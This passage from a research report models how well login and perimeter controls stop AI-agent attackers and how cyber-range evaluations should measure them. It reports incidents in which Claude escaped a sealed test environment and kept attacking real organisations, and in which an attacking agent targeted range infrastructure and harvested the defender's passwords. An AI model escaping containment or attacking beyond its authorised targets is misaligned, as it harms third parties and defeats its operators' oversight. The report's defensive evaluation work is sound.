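Whether a control is a hard barrier depends on the attacker's resources. Blocking an IP address stops an attacker who has no other, but most attackers can rent another for very little. The table assumes an attacker who can rent addresses and pay for CAPTCHA solutions.

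| Control | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Passkey, with no weaker method allowed | Hard barrier | A password and a fake site cannot produce a valid signature. |
| Text-message code or phone prompt | Both | Guessing a code is hopeless if the service caps wrong codes, but each message to a user is another chance to trick them. |
| Compliant-device rule | Hard barrier | An outside machine stays non-compliant however often it tries. |
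| Token binding | Hard barrier | A copied token fails without the key on the user's device. |
| Account lockout | Both | It stops guesses at a locked account, but the attacker can wait or try other accounts. |
| Rate limit | Friction | The attacker can wait or use more addresses or accounts. |
| WAF | Both | It blocks a recognised request every time, but the attacker can keep changing the request. |
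| IP blocklist | Friction | The attacker can rent an unlisted address. |
| CAPTCHA | Friction | The attacker can buy solutions. |
| Bot score | Mostly friction | The attacker needs a browser or account with a good history, which may be hard to get in large numbers. |

An address rule can also be a hard barrier if it lists the addresses it allows, not those it blocks. But even that might not have been enough for the ConnectWise applications. According to ITPro's *ConnectWise breach*, one of them normally connected from private addresses in Microsoft's cloud, and the attackers might have found a way to connect from there too.

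The security firm Praetorian applies the same distinction inside a network. Software that looks for suspicious behaviour makes attackers work harder to avoid detection, while dividing the network into segments can make it impossible for a compromised workstation to reach an important server.

A hard barrier can still fail if the attacker gets the missing item another way. Anthropic counts the random placement of the operating system's code in memory as a hard barrier, because an attacker who doesn't know where the code is cannot reliably alter it. But in one attack on Linux, Mythos Preview used a separate flaw to find the code's location. MFA also protects an account only if the login software enforces it, and Anthropic says the model found flaws in web applications that let someone log in without the password or the two-factor code.

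### When repetition helps

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, so that one failure tells us nothing about the next. The formula for password spraying then applies to n attempts of any kind:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt independently has a p = 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%. A control that stops 99% of attempts would reduce p to 0.01% and the chance of at least one success to about 1%. But an attacker who can make 10,000 attempts would again have a chance of about 63%.

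The formula's answer is far too high if the attempts fail for the same reason. If the attacker's only method targets an application the company doesn't use, as in most of the 16 failed ConnectWise cases that iTnews reported, trying it 100 times is no better than trying it once.

The table compares three invented groups of companies. In each group, a single attempt on a randomly chosen company succeeds 1% of the time.

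| Situation | 1 attempt | 10 attempts on one company | 100 attempts on one company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every company is vulnerable, and each attempt works 1% of the time | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 1 in 10 companies is vulnerable, and each attempt there works 10% of the time | 1% | 6.5% | 10% |
| 1 in 100 companies is vulnerable, and every attempt there works | 1% | 1% | 1% |

But if the attacker makes one attempt on each of 100 companies, the chance of at least one success is 63% in all three situations, although each company's risk is still 1%. So cheap attempts help an attacker who will accept any victim more than one who wants a particular company.

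The published counts for one large campaign are hard to reconcile. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) reports, citing the security firm CrowdStrike, that a Chinese espionage group, Vapor Panda, used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and compromised at least nine. If nine is the full count, the success rate was at most about 4.5%. The Vanguard USA, also citing CrowdStrike, reports about 140 breached targets in 11 days. The two figures may count different things, such as organisations and individual systems.

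Agents can also read the error from a failed attempt and try something different, while a simple program might send the same request 100 times. When Mythos Preview attacked the FreeBSD operating system, it needed a value with more than 4 billion possibilities. It worked out most of the value from information the server gave to anyone who asked, so it needed only a few guesses. A large number of possibilities gives little protection if the attacker can find the value another way.

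Using more computing power on a single attempt can also help, though it cannot produce a private key the attacker lacks. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a study of AISI's two ranges, found that each tenfold increase in computing power brought roughly the same additional progress, and found no plateau.

### What an attempt costs

If attempts are independent and each costs c, the expected cost of one success is

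cost per success = c / p

*Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, from the anonymous website LLM Wiki, puts the cost of one attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's simulated networks at about £65. This is only a rough guide to the cost of model use, and the model did not complete either range. At £65 an attempt and a 1% success rate, one success would cost £6,500 on average. A control that stops 99% of otherwise successful attempts would raise that to £650,000. A hard barrier would reduce the success rate to zero, so more attempts would not help.

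An attacker makes a profit on average if p × V is greater than c, where p is the success rate, V is the gain from each success and c is the cost of each attempt. If V is £10,000 (an invented figure) and c is £65, any success rate above 0.65% is profitable. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) likewise argues that agents attacking thousands of targets can be profitable even if they rarely succeed.

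Some costs arise only once. The personal blog post *Failure got cheap*, by lucavauda, restates a simple formula from a 2025 paper by Carlini and colleagues:

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding and exploiting the flaw

In an invented example, an attacker can earn £100 per victim and preparation costs £5,000, so a program with 40 vulnerable users is not worth attacking. If an agent cuts the preparation cost to £65, one victim is enough to make the attack profitable. Cheaper preparation can therefore expose small companies and obscure software even if agents are no better than people at getting past any particular control.

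Some attackers don't pay for their attempts. The Vanguard USA reports that Amazon's decoy systems recorded a campaign in which attackers ran agents on stolen keys to AI services and had those agents search for more keys. A defence that only makes an agent use more computing power would do little to deter this group. It might still slow them down, especially if each attempt also used up an account or an address.

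Friction can still slow AI systems, as it does people, and make them more expensive to run. Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* describes a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to analyse programs that a tool had scrambled to make them hard to read. Heavy scrambling sharply increased the cost and time. Some of the defences exploited limits on the model's budget or on how much text it could handle at once, so an attacker with a larger budget or a newer model might get further. The test involved no login or perimeter controls.

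### When defenders end the attack

Repetition is less useful if each failure might alert the defenders. Let d be the chance that an attempt fails and leads them to shut the attacker out for good. If p and d stay the same and the attacker keeps trying until one of these things happens, then

P(success before shut-out) = p / (p + d)

| Chance that an attempt leads to a shut-out (d) | No login control (p = 1%) | Control that stops 99% of attempts (p = 0.01%) |
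|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 50% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 17% | 0.2% |
| 20% | 4.8% | 0.05% |

Without detection, the control only delays an attacker who never gives up. If each failed attempt carries even a 1% chance of the attacker being shut out, the control cuts the overall chance of success from 50% to 1%. Friction therefore works much better when a person or system also responds to the failures.

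Defenders have to respond quickly. In Roth's words, an alert "can arrive in seconds", but the decision to take a system offline can take an hour. An agent that makes one independent attempt a minute, each with a 1% chance of success, has about a 45% chance of getting in during that hour. If a rate limit holds it to one attempt every ten minutes, the chance falls to about 6%. An attack that uses only a few requests would leave much less time to respond. MeriTalk cites research by the security company Elastic in which attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection.

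A large number of alerts can slow the response. Irregular warns that attackers may generate so much noise that human analysts cannot keep up. According to the industry briefing summarised by Fastly, logging and response software can also slow down or fail when many agents attack at once. A system that locks accounts or blocks requests automatically need not wait for an analyst, but it must still handle the load.

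Attackers also differ in how much they lose when they are detected. Daniel Fabian, who leads Google's red teams, thinks espionage groups avoid noisy, unpredictable agents because they could lose expensive tools and access if detected, according to IT-Administrator's *KI gegen KI* ("AI against AI", 2026). Ransomware groups and criminals who sell access to networks can accept more failures because they attack so many organisations. Being blocked by one company may hardly affect them unless that company shares what it learned with others.

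### Estimating a whole intrusion

Most organisations have more than one possible way in. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) combines the routes into one formula. An attacker has to get past every layer of defence on a route, but needs only one route:

P(route) = b₁ × b₂ × b₃ …

P(breach) = 1 − (1 − P(route 1)) × (1 − P(route 2)) …

If an attacker has a 10% chance of getting past each of three layers, a route through all three has a 0.1% chance of success. With 100 such routes, the chance that at least one works is about 9.5%. The publication presents these numbers as illustrations, not measurements.

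A smaller example shows what MFA might add. Suppose a company has two ways in, a login with a stolen password that works 30% of the time and a flaw in a web application that works 20% of the time. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.70 × 0.80 = 44%

Now the company puts MFA on 90% of its accounts, and MFA stops 99% of attempts on those accounts. The login route works on the 10% of accounts without MFA and 1% of the time on the rest:

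0.30 × (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 3.3%

The total success rate falls to 1 − 0.967 × 0.80 ≈ 22.6%. MFA cuts the login route's success rate by 89% but the total by only about half, because it has no effect on the web flaw. The table also includes a WAF that halves the web route's success rate. All these inputs are illustrative.

| Controls | Login route | Web-flaw route | At least one works |
|---|---|---|---|
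| Neither | 30% | 20% | 44.0% |
| MFA | 3.3% | 20% | 22.6% |
| WAF | 30% | 10% | 37.0% |
| Both | 3.3% | 10% | 12.9% |

MFA lowers the total by 21 percentage points without the WAF and by 24 with it. The measured effect of one control therefore applies only to the combination of other controls in place when it was measured.

### Routes that are not independent

A company that neglects its passwords may also neglect its web server. If every company with an exploitable web flaw also has a login the attacker could use, the total success rate is 30% without MFA and about 21% with it, a drop of 9 points. If no company has both weaknesses, the rate falls from 50% to 23%, a drop of 27 points. The single-route figures are the same in both cases, so estimating how much MFA would help also requires knowing how often the weaknesses occur together.

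The calculation also assumes that MFA doesn't change how hard the attacker works on the web flaw. An attacker with limited time may turn to the web application after failing to log in. If the extra effort raises the success rate there from 20% to 30%, the total with MFA is 32%, not 22.6%. This shift matters less for an attacker with many agents, who can work on both routes at once and may have little spare effort to redirect.

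CISA says that agent frameworks let attackers pursue a greater variety of attack paths. Storm-0940 may have switched from one path to another, since its password guesses failed but its stolen application credentials worked. However, IBTimes UK reports that technical evidence links the two activities, and this link does not show that the group used the credentials because the guesses had failed.

A second case is more relevant, although its source is an opinion newsletter. amuseonx's *The Right Answer to AI-Enabled Hacking Is Defensive Overmatch* reports that a startup called Cathedral used AI agents to get into some of Anthropic's sales, HR and IT systems. Anthropic disputes Cathedral's description of the incident. It says that Cathedral spent several days trying to get into its software directly before turning to tools connected to outside suppliers. It is unclear which controls stopped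 the direct attempts.

Routes can also share a defence. The Cloud Security Alliance names MFA, short sessions and limits on outgoing traffic as controls that can protect many routes at once. Suppose 100 routes share a login control that an attacker gets past 10% of the time, and the rest of each route works 1% of the time. Each route then has a 0.1% chance of success. If the login control either fails on every route or holds on every route, the total chance of a breach is about 6.3%, compared with 9.5% if it fails or holds independently on each route.

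### Ten stolen passwords

The 3.3% estimate for the login route assumes that the attacker has one stolen password. If the attacker has ten, from randomly chosen accounts, and 90% of accounts have MFA, the chance that at least one of the ten lacks it is

1 − 0.90^10 ≈ 65%

| Accounts with MFA | 1 stolen password | 10 stolen passwords | 100 stolen passwords |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 65% | Over 99.9% |
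| 99% | 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

MFA may stop an attacker at each account it protects, but if some accounts lack it, it only slows down an attacker with many passwords, who can keep trying accounts until they get into one. Raising coverage from 90% to 99% helps much more against this attacker than a nine-point gain might seem to, because it cuts the share of unprotected accounts tenfold, from 10% to 1%.

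These percentages are not success rates, because some of the passwords may no longer work. In the two-route example, if each of ten passwords has an independent 30% chance of working, the total chance of a breach is 97.7% without MFA and 42.6% with it. If all ten come from one old leak and there is a 30% chance that they all still work, and otherwise none do, the total is 44% without MFA and 36.4% with it. The same MFA coverage therefore lowers the chance of a breach by 55 percentage points in the first case and by less than eight in the second.

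The accounts without MFA are also unlikely to be a random 10% of all accounts. If the stolen passwords belong to office staff and only service accounts lack MFA, the attacker's chance of finding an account without it may be close to zero, but the chance is 100% if malware took the passwords from a contractor whose accounts have no MFA. Instead of guessing, an organisation can check which of its exposed passwords belong to accounts without MFA.

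### The best measured effects

Measured inputs would make the estimates above more useful, but they exist for only some of the controls. An empty cell in the table means there seems to be no published measurement of how many attacks the control stops. The confidence column shows how well each result is likely to predict the control's effect on an AI attacker in a real organisation.

The percentages cannot go directly into the breach formula together, because some are percentages of login attempts and others are of web requests or network addresses. Blocking a request also does not necessarily prevent a break-in. There seems to be no published test of the same AI agent against the same organisation with and without one of these controls.

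| Control | Best measured effect | Population measured | AI agents tested? | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA, mostly codes and prompts | Stopped 98.56% of attacks with a correct password (Meyer and colleagues) | 7,861 Microsoft business accounts with leaked passwords, 2022 | No | Moderate for password attacks, low for attacks that deceive the user |
| Passkeys and security keys | Stopped every attempt, but in a very small sample (Doerfler and colleagues) | Google accounts, 2018 | No | High against fake sites, mainly because of how the signature works |
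| Conditional access | | | | |
| Token binding | | | | |
| Account lockout | Affected almost 98% of more than 151,000 failed guesses (Tom's Hardware) | 327 accounts at eight organisations, 2026 | Yes | Low, because there was no comparison without lockout |
| Rate limits | | | | |
| WAF | Two open-source WAFs blocked 94.3% to 100% of one system's SQL injection inputs (Karakoc and Yilmaz) | Inputs written by three language models | No, only models that wrote the inputs | Low outside SQL injection |
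| IP reputation | The best free list contained 50.5% of scanners on one network and 14.6% on another (Deri and Fusco) | An Italian service provider and a European university | No | Low, because appearing on a list is not the same as being stopped |
| CAPTCHA puzzles | Stopped none of the solving services' attempts on reCAPTCHA v2 (*Broken Gates*) | The researchers' own login pages | Yes, with mixed results | Moderate that paying attackers can pass |
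| Bot scores | reCAPTCHA v3 stopped 77% of solving services' attempts on average (*Broken Gates*) | The researchers' own login pages | Yes; most attempts passed with an established account | Low, because the result depends heavily on the browser and account |

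## Putting the controls into AI evaluations

To test AI attackers with and without MFA or a WAF, researchers need a range on which they can switch the control on and off. Free software can supply most of the controls. Imitating people and commercial risk scores is harder, as is paying for enough runs.

### Building each control

| Control | How to build it | What the copy lacks |
|---|---|---|
| MFA | Run an identity provider inside the range and keep second factors out of the agent's reach | Real people |
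| Conditional access | Issue certificates to simulated company laptops and refuse logins without one | A provider's risk estimates |
| Account lockout | Set a lockout policy in Active Directory | Very little |
| Rate limits | Cap requests at a reverse proxy, a server that receives requests on an application's behalf | Very little |
| WAF | Run ModSecurity and the Core Rule Set on the same proxy | Vendors' own rules and emergency updates |
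| IP reputation | Give the agent several source addresses and rate each one in a local list | Lists that change with real attacks |
| Bot checks | Require proof of work or a puzzle hosted in the range | Browser and account history |

The identity provider could be Keycloak, an open-source program that *CyberPersistBench* already uses in five of its tasks. The builders would connect every application to it except any they want to leave as a realistic gap, such as an old VPN. If employees use one-time codes, the secret keys have to stay on simulated phones that the agent can't reach, because an agent with the keys could calculate the codes itself.

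A small program can play the employee who receives login prompts. In the simplest version, it approves each unexpected prompt with a fixed probability, say 1%. An agent that sends 50 prompts then has a 39% chance of getting one approved. If the simulated employee reports the third prompt and the agent loses access to the account, the chance falls to 3%. Builders therefore need to publish the rule for reporting prompts as well as the approval rate. They could base a range of rates to try on Google's 2018 data, in which 1% of phishers and 10% of targeted attackers got past prompts.

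Lockout is easy to copy, but a short test exaggerates its effect. In the earlier example of 864 guesses per account a day, a one-hour test would allow only 36, while an attacker who can wait for weeks would get many more. Rate limits raise the same problem, so evaluators should report how long the agent had.

A range with a WAF also needs harmless traffic, because otherwise a WAF that blocks every request would look perfect. Simulated customers can browse the website during each run while the evaluators count how many of them the WAF blocks.

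To test IP reputation checks, the agent could start with a rented server's address and buy home addresses from a simulated seller, perhaps at the 50 cents apiece that SocksEscort charged. The test would show how much an agent has to spend to avoid the blocklist, provided it can't fake an address for free. AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, had a flaw of this kind. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range, NCSC urges orgs to revisit* (2026) reports that a misconfigured router let the model disguise its connections as coming from inside the range, so it could reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

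### Risk scores and live services

Microsoft, Google and Cloudflare can score the risk of a login or web request by comparing it with traffic from a huge number of other users. A range has no such traffic, and its simulated employees don't have years of login history. Builders could replace the risk score with a stand-in that flags a chosen share of the agent's logins and a smaller share of the employees' logins. Varying those shares would show how good a risk score has to be to stop the agent, but not how good any company's score is.

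Testing against the live services would answer that question, but it raises legal problems. A company can authorise an attack on its own accounts, but not on other customers, and it needs the provider's permission to attack shared systems. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access to a computer an offence. It is unclear how such laws would apply to an agent that attacks unauthorised systems against its operators' wishes.

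According to Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026), Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cyber evaluations and found three incidents in which Claude reached the internet from a supposedly sealed environment and broke into real organisations. Claude had been told it had no internet access. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached real systems but kept attacking, while a newer research prototype stopped. Such incidents were rare, but a test against a live service would give every run the outside access that Claude got by mistake in these incidents.

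Stronger controls could also make an attacking agent harder to contain. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), when the attacking agent could not reach its intended targets, it turned to the range's own infrastructure and the defender's machine. In another run, it read the defender's instructions on a shared computer and found administrator passwords there. The researchers then moved the two agents to separate machines.

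A staging copy of a real platform avoids some of these problems because the owner can authorise the test and isolate the copy. AISI's two-week test of its own staging copy revealed a cloud misconfiguration that let attackers impersonate other users. A purpose-built range would probably contain such a flaw only if somebody had planted it.

### Changing one control at a time

Both sides of the ablation need the same model, tasks, token budget and random seeds. The seeds determine details of the simulated network, such as which employee reuses a password, so matching them means each network is tested both with and without the control. An agent can still act differently when the seeds match, so the evaluators need many runs.

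Testing every combination of seven controls would require 2⁷ = 128 versions of the range, but three controls would require only eight. With ten runs of each version, the evaluators would have 80 runs, split into 40 with MFA and 40 without, and split equally for each of the other two controls as well. Testing the three controls separately against a shared baseline would take 160 runs to get groups of the same size.

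The drawback of this saving is that the result for MFA is an average over networks with and without the other controls. If the WAF stops almost every run that includes it, that half of the runs provides very little information about MFA.

Small interactions between controls are practically impossible to measure this way. In the earlier example of a company with two ways in, MFA lowered the chance of a breach by 21 percentage points without a WAF and by 24 with one. Detecting that difference would take about 8,400 runs of each of the four combinations of MFA and WAF.

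If MFA stops every run at the login page, evaluators can start a second set of runs with the access a successful login would have given the agent, then multiply the two success rates.

### How many runs are enough

If p₁ is the agent's true success rate without the control and p₂ its rate with it, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

runs. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a control that lowers success from 60% to 30%,

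n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.09 ≈ 39,

or roughly 40 runs per group.

| Success without the control | Success with it | Runs needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10% | About 11 |
| 60% | 30% | About 40 |
| 60% | 50% | About 385 |
| 10% | 5% | About 430 |

With ten runs per group, the power to detect a fall from 60% to 30% is only about 29%. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 achieved these two rates on The Last Ones in May, with ten attempts each. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a p-value of 0.37, so a gap this large would not be unusual even if the two models were equally capable.

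Forty runs per group may be affordable. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, so two groups of 40 such runs would cost about $13,400 and take 51 days if run one after another. But SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* advertises hosting many copies of a range at once. Failed runs might cost more than successful ones if the agent keeps trying until its budget runs out.

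### What to record

Defences that slow an attacker can double its costs without changing the outcome. Evaluators should therefore record where each run stopped, how long it took, what it cost and how many alerts it triggered. They should also check whether employees and customers could still use the systems.

*CyberPersistBench*, published by the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in September 2026, does much of this. After an agent tries to secure lasting access to a compromised machine, the evaluators revoke the original credentials, restart services or reboot the machine, and check whether the access survives. They score six levels of progress, from writing valid files to surviving a reboot or similar restart. In the main set of 203 tasks, the biggest drop in success came between writing the files and getting the system to accept them.

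An agent also fails if it damages the machine's legitimate services. DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept its access through every disruption in 40.9% of the main tasks, but passed only 37.9% once the evaluators counted such damage.

### Results with native controls on and off

The comparison with built-in controls on and off covered 128 of these tasks and five agents. Each agent had three attempts per task and needed to succeed once.

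| Agent | Controls off | Controls on | Change in percentage points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.6% | 13.3% | −27.3 | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 40.6% | 10.9% | −29.7 | 73% |
| GLM-5.2 | 34.4% | 10.2% | −24.2 | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33.6% | 8.6% | −25.0 | 74% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 18.8% | 5.5% | −13.3 | 71% |

The controls cut every agent's success rate by about 70% in relative terms. Kimi K2.6 lost the fewest percentage points, but only because it solved few tasks without them. Agents mostly repeated blocked commands with small changes instead of looking for another method.

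These percentages don't apply to login and perimeter controls, because the agents already have access. In 73 of the 128 tasks, the control checks that software has a valid signature before the system installs or loads it. In ten tasks, the control restricts which keys and certificates can open a remote login. That is closer to a login control, but the totals don't show its effect separately.

The researchers also left out 75 tasks for systems that lack a standard defence, so the average effect across all 203 tasks would probably be smaller. Each attempt ended after 40 turns, and an agent with more turns might have got past more of the controls.

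### Adding AI defenders

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compared ranges with and without AI defenders. The researchers work partly for Alias Robotics, which develops one of the defending models, alias2-mini, and for CYBER RANGES, which sells cyber ranges. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* promotes the technology as "a military-grade asset". Both companies could benefit from a finding that undefended ranges are too easy and AI defenders work.

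Claude Opus 4.6 attacked two networks from MHBench, an open-source set of ranges, for up to an hour each. The table shows how many flags (hidden strings of text) it captured.

| Defending agents | Network of 6 machines | Network of 30 machines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 of 6 | 20 of 30 |
| One agent on one machine | 4 of 6 | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| One agent on every machine | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |
| One agent controlling all machines | 0 of 6 | 0 of 30 |

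The zeros for the larger network came from defenders' firewall rules that made every server unreachable. A company could not operate that way, and the rules would have failed a check on whether legitimate services still worked.

The paper also credits one defender on the larger network with protecting 40% of the flags, because the attacker captured 18 of 30. But the attacker captured only 20 without a defender, so the defender may have protected just two.

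The next tests used two commercial ranges, one modelled on a company and the other on a healthcare provider and a government agency. The defenders had a 30-minute head start and administrator passwords for every machine.

| Range and defender | Machines taken | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Company, no defender | 11 | 4 hours 11 minutes |
| Company, Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Company, alias2-mini | 11 | 4 hours 45 minutes |
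| Two organisations, no defender | 16 | About 48 hours over several sessions |
| Two organisations, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 6 hours 53 minutes |
| Two organisations, alias2-mini | 0 | 4 hours 39 minutes |

On the company range, the attacker won all three times but took nearly three times as long against the Opus 4.6 defender. A table that recorded only wins would not show this delay. Each defended condition was run only once, so the delay could be partly luck.

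The comparison for the two organisations exaggerates the defenders' effect, because the attacker that faced no defenders had far more time. In its first session, which lasted 4 hours 10 minutes, it took over only three machines. The attacker that faced defenders took over none in a similar period.

Login controls may have contributed to the last result in the table. The alias2-mini defender mistakenly put its firewall rules on its own machine, and the researchers attribute its success mainly to strong passwords and fail2ban, a program that temporarily blocks addresses after repeated failed logins. Those protections were presumably also in place in the run without a defender, where the attacker eventually won, partly by cracking a shared administrator password, so they may have delayed the attacker without being able to stop it.

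### Network layout or passwords

*Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026) reports 20 more attacks on the same two commercial ranges, with the same companies taking part. Claude Opus 4.6 imitated five state-linked hacking groups against both defending models. It won all ten attacks on the company range, while each of the ten on the two-organisation range ended in a successful defence or a stalemate.

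Balassone and colleagues conclude that network layout was "the sole determinant" of who won. The company range has a flat network that an intruder can move around easily, while the other range has firewalls between its segments. But the company range also has preset passwords on its security tools and passwords that work on several systems. Ten runs on each range show that the results are consistent, but they can't separate the effect of the layout from the effect of the passwords. A better test would change the preset passwords on the company range and leave its layout alone.

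Counting only wins also hides the defenders' effect. On the company range, the attacker compromised an average of 4.6 machines against Opus 4.6 and 9.8 against alias2-mini. The labels are also inconsistent, since two compromised machines counted as a win for the attacker on the company range but as a successful defence on the other range, where the attacker broke in after the defender's session had ended.

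### The first hardened range from AISI

In June 2026, the US research organisation RAND called for tests with active defenders. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code capture-the-flag challenges from an earlier study with human participants. In that study, people using 2025 chatbots almost never solved the harder challenges in up to eight hours. Claude Code solved each challenge in under an hour, at a total cost of less than $20. Sperisen and colleagues warn that tests with defenders are more complex and expensive to build, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. The gap between Opus 4.6 and alias2-mini on the company range illustrates this dependence on skill.

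AISI announced plans for hardened and defended ranges in April, and results from the Zero Energy range followed on 1 December. SpecterOps helped build the range, and the NCSC helped review its security design. The range has three separate Active Directory systems, single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators and endpoint protection. Agents start with network access but no domain credentials and have to gain administrative control of the research domain. The builders did not deliberately create a route to that goal.

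GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reports that Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and that the models solved it the first time AISI used it. The newspaper says GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours. That is far below the median of 15.4 hours reported by Help Net Security, so the newspaper's figure may be for the fastest run.

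Zero Energy delivers only part of the April plan. It has automated endpoint protection but no people or AI agents responding to attacks. The NCSC's Peter Haigh says in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* that the results do not show a model could evade a capable security team.

The published accounts don't specify whether single sign-on required a second factor, or whether the range had account lockout or a web application firewall. They also include no comparison of the same network with its protections on and off. The two Astra models evidently overcame whatever controls they met, but it is unknown how much those controls slowed them down.

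### Could added controls hide progress?

A range with more controls may give less warning of new abilities. GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero on Zero Energy, as would a model with no hacking skills. The next models tested succeeded every time. Anyone watching only the completion rate would have seen no progress until the range was already too easy. An MFA prompt that every agent fails would hide progress in the same way.

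Leaving out the controls would make the test too easy for the strongest models, which now complete most of The Last Ones. Evaluators can avoid a test that is either too easy or too hard by reporting results both with and without the controls. Suppose one model succeeds in 30% of runs without a control and 3% with it, and its successor succeeds in 60% and 6%. The successor is a better attacker, but the control still cuts its success rate by 90%. If the successor instead succeeded in 60% and 30%, the control would cut its success rate by only half.

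Testing models both with and without the controls roughly doubles the number of runs. To save money, evaluators could test older models only without the controls and run both conditions only for the strongest new ones.
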